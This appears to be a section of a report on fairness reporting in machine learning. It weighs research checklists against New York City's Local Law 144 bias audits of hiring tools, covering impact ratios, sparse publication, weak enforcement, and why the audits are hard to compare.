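Tomar's paper is a hard test for a checklist because it already reports more than most papers do. It gives formulas for its metrics, the minimum group size, the full selection rule and the number of seeds. Both REFORMS and the checklist from Han and colleagues would still require additions to its main text and configuration appendix.

| Checklist item | What the paper gives | What it would have to add |
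|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: dataset statistics | Tasks, years and number of splits | Outcomes by group, and the size of each training and test set |
| Han and colleagues: combining groups | The largest difference between groups | A reason for using it |
| Han and colleagues: combining classes | The larger of the differences in true and false positive rates | A reason for using it |
| REFORMS 5e: hyperparameters | The values used | The range considered, and how Tomar chose from it |
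| REFORMS 6a: separation of training and test data | A separate validation split for setting thresholds | A justification for choosing the winning method on test data |
| REFORMS 7b: uncertainty | Intervals for the main rates | An interval for the 13.3-point loss of accuracy under threshold optimization |

The missing dataset statistics are the most serious gap. The appendix explains why Tomar capped the number of rows in each split but doesn't give the cap. With about a dozen race-and-sex groups, two outcomes and 112 combinations of task and split, full counts would take roughly 2,700 numbers per seed. These belong in a file, and Tomar has released the code and the tables behind the published figures. But Tomar points out that regulators and buyers work from the report, not the code, so the paper should include at least a summary.

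Choosing the recommended model on test data usually exaggerates its fairness. This is less of a problem here than in most papers and has little effect on the main results, because Tomar mainly studies how often the recommendation changes, not how fair that model is.

Tomar does not state the ordinary model's decision threshold in the main text or the configuration appendix. Neither checklist would prompt Tomar to report it, but a model card would.

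## Does requiring disclosure make fairness results comparable?

Researchers can ignore most checklists, but some employers must by law publish fairness results. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city prescribes the formula for measuring bias, the groups to compare and the contents of the summary, so the law is a good test of whether disclosure rules produce comparable results.

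Disclosure requirements have mostly not made fairness results comparable so far. Few employers have posted audits, and the published ones apply the same formula to very different kinds of data.

### The impact ratio

The law's main measure is the impact ratio. If $S_g$ is the selection rate of category $g$, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, then

$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{S_g}{\max_h S_h}.$$

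The category with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1. The ratio measures demographic parity, so it doesn't account for whether the applicants were qualified. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

Auditors calculate the ratios separately for two sex categories, seven race or ethnicity categories and their 14 combinations. These rows come from a worked example in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

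| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Only the last ratio is below 0.8, and it would rise to 0.90 if the tool had selected one more woman from that category.

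Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of people in a category who score above the median score of all applicants.

The published summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their rates and the impact ratios. It must also say how many of the people the tool assessed are of unknown sex or race. The example has 250 such people, and the calculations exclude them.

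An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could leave out their ratio, the only one below 0.8. But the summary must still explain the exclusion and give the category's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio.

Detailed counts also help readers catch mistakes, including one in the city's example. The race table shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, a rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.97. The intersectional table shows 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women selected. Those counts add up to 172 of 395, a rate of 43.5%, which would lower the ratio to 0.84.

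### Few employers post an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find these audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, 13 (3%) had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool, and 11 had posted both.

These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of non-compliance, because nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different legal duties. An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't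 cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with low ratios before the students began searching, though the researchers could not find out why.

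If employers withhold unfavorable audits, the published ones will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, which is consistent with selective publication but does not prove it.

### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department. City officials had found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

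Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took those 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. Even a careful review would therefore have missed the larger gap, because officials could learn nothing from it about employers that had published none.

Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts such audits, report that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would be unlikely to see any with so few working channels for complaints and no way to tell which employers the law covers.

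Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These suggest political interest, but they don't show that more employers are complying.

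### Why the published audits are hard to compare

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), is the most complete study of the audits themselves. They collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This result counts audits with at least one low ratio, whereas the figure of nine out of 386 counts individual ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and these were spread at random, an audit with all 23 ratios would have a 42% chance of containing at least one. The later sample is also much larger. Readers who saw only "2% below the threshold" and "53% below the threshold" would greatly overestimate how much the studies disagree.

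The audits have a similar problem. They share a formula, but the law leaves much of the estimand open.

The first difficulty is that the figures an employer posts may not describe its own applicants. An auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and an employer may post the result if it contributed some of the data or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Some reports from different companies, all from audits by DCI Consulting, appeared to contain results from the same analysis, with no indication of this.

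The rules allow auditors to use test data instead of real applicants' data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. A table based on random scores can have all the required columns and still give no information about the tool.

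For tools that give scores, the median is often the wrong threshold for calculating impact ratios. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. Another employer could post the same audit but interview everyone above the median, and its ratio for interviews would be 0.92.

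Auditors even apply the simple formula differently. By definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. One cause is disagreement about whether a very small category can serve as the comparison group. Suppose a category with 1% of applicants has a selection rate of 60%, while the rate is 50% for white applicants and 42% for Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 if the small category is the comparison group and 0.84 if white applicants are.

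A higher selection rate is not always better for applicants, because two of the audited tools selected people who showed signs of cheating. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

Missing demographic data may matter most. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and in several audits there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and there are $x$ applicants of unknown group, its true selection rate must satisfy

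$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le S\le\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

if all the unknown applicants belong to that group. In the city's example, Black applicants have $s=170$, $n=390$ and $x=250$, so their rate could be anywhere from 27% to 66%. With the white rate held at 51.7%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

Few real audits would be at those extremes. If the unknown applicants have the same racial mix as the known ones, about 38 of them are Black and the range narrows to 0.77–0.94. Under this assumption, 28% of the impact ratios in the real audits could fall below 0.8, compared with 70% under the first assumption.

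Results are no easier to compare over time. The team found only 13 successors from 2024 for 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and some new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without a version number for the tool, readers can't tell whether a changed ratio reflects a new model or new applicants.

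A reader can usually compare groups within one audit if few applicants have an unknown demographic group. Comparing two employers is rarely justified, because the reader would have to know that both audits covered similar jobs, used each employer's own applicants, and applied a threshold close to the one used in practice. In 62% of the audits, the team could not identify which job was covered.

The law has still made some useful analysis possible. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their bounds only because the city requires a count of applicants whose demographics are unknown. They also combined the results of all 116 audits into one public dataset, which took six researchers hundreds of hours. They recommend a central repository, a machine-readable format and permanent copies of old audits, which would save later researchers most of that work.

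### Do checklists change research papers?

Evidence about research checklists is harder to interpret. A review can measure adherence, which is how many of the requested items papers report. Adherence alone does not show whether the checklist had any effect, because careful authors might have reported the same items without it.

The first TRIPOD guideline appeared in 2015. In the antimicrobial resistance papers that Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues reviewed, external evaluation did not clearly become more common over the following decade, which suggests that publishing a guideline does not guarantee rapid improvement. But the sample has no papers from before 2015, so it can't show whether evaluation would have been worse without TRIPOD.

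Wang and Russakovsky's error-bar count could serve as a rough baseline for the NeurIPS checklist, since their sample of fairness papers ends around 2021, when NeurIPS introduced the checklist. Repeating the count on newer papers would give a before-and-after comparison, but any improvement might still come from better software, stricter reviewers or a general change in habits.

A comparison group helps separate these causes. Suppose the share of papers with error bars rises from 40% to 55% at a conference that introduces a checklist, and from 42% to 52% at a similar conference without one. The simple before-and-after estimate is 15 percentage points. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change at the second conference:

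$$(55-40)-(52-42)=5.$$

These invented figures would suggest an effect of 5 points if the two conferences would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A conference could avoid that assumption by randomly assigning papers to different versions of its checklist. In either design, reviewers should check the papers themselves, because authors can tick "Yes" for an item that the paper reports badly.

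Local Law 144 is better evidence that a rule can shape what people report. The audits cite the law, and nearly all of them cover exactly the categories it requires, which is hard to explain without the law. Wright and colleagues argue that null compliance makes it impossible to tell from the published audits whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### When does a checklist become box-ticking?

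In an early study of fairness checklists, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) examined how the checklists would fit into people's work. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, beginning with 14 interviews. They drafted a checklist covering six stages, from planning a system to updating it after launch, then revised it in workshops where participants marked which items would be easy or difficult.

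Fairness work at these companies often depended on a few committed individuals with no formal process behind them. Practitioners thought a checklist could give such people more authority and make their work routine, but only if it fitted how teams already worked and had the organization's support.

Madaio and colleagues criticize yes-or-no checklists for turning difficult decisions into what looks like simple compliance. They cite aviation as a warning. Manufacturers designed many of its checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together. In structural engineering, checklists are meant to ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. Madaio and colleagues consider this a better model for AI ethics, where people may not know all the risks in advance or agree on what fairness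 means.

The study shows what practitioners wanted, not whether the finished checklist made any product fairer. It also concerns decisions during development, whereas a reporting checklist only has to get information to readers. A request for specific information is harder to satisfy with an empty answer. "Did you examine results by group?" can be answered with a tick, while "Give the number of actual positives in each group" produces a figure that readers can use. But people can fill in even a table of numbers mechanically, as New York's random test data show, so the checklist must also request the source of the numbers.

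### Is mandatory disclosure worth the burden?

One objection is that disclosure takes too much work. New York employers must hire an auditor every year, often for a tool they lease. Neither the employer nor the auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it complied with the law by not using its automated tools for New York jobs. This may help or hurt applicants, depending on how good the tools are.

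For research papers the burden is much smaller, because the authors already have the model's predictions and can produce group counts with a few lines of code. Rerunning training many times would take more computation, so it makes sense to require fewer reruns for large models. When a paper leaves out information, every reader who tries to reconstruct the result has to do the work instead, as Gerchick and colleagues found.

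### False assurance

A published audit can also make people trust a tool more than they should. One vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version gave no group sizes. A dashboard based entirely on test data marked every result green. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

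A real improvement in a fairness metric can also mislead. In Tomar's experiments, an audit that reported only the smaller difference by race or sex would have hidden the levelling down caused by threshold optimization.

This is a good reason to stop companies from turning a disclosure into a certificate. It is a weaker reason to abolish disclosure, because companies could make the same claims without publishing any figures, and the counts let outsiders challenge those claims. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that any overall verdict should follow published guidelines. Until such guidelines exist, an audit could report its results without a verdict.

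### Fixing one metric too early

Critics of a standard metric can point to the median rule, which many auditors must apply though perhaps few employers select applicants that way. The choice of required groups has also limited what audits report. Nearly all cover only race and sex, the legal minimum, so applicants learn nothing from them about results by age or disability.

The city revised its calculation for scoring tools after public comments on its first draft, but such revisions make old and new results harder to compare. Publishing the underlying rates avoids this problem. If an employer published each group's selection rate at several thresholds, including the one it used, readers could calculate the impact ratio and see whether it worsened at higher thresholds.

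### Small groups

Some critics worry that detailed disclosure will produce unreliable figures or reveal information about individuals. New York adopted its 2% rule to avoid unreliable figures. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, auditors used the rule to omit 20% of impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

The rule is a poor test of reliability because it depends on a group's share of the data instead of its size. In an audit of a million applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 19,000 people, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of less than half a percentage point. In the city's second worked example, which has only 168 applicants, a category of four people stays in because it makes up 2.4% of the total. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives the category the maximum impact ratio of 1.00. A minimum number of people per group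 would be a better test.

Protecting applicants' privacy requires a separate rule. If a category has one applicant and a selection rate of 0%, anyone who knows that person applied can learn that the tool rejected them. The city requires auditors to publish the size and rate even of excluded categories, which helps readers but does not protect that applicant. Auditors could do so by combining several years of data for the same tool, or by naming the category but withholding its exact figures.
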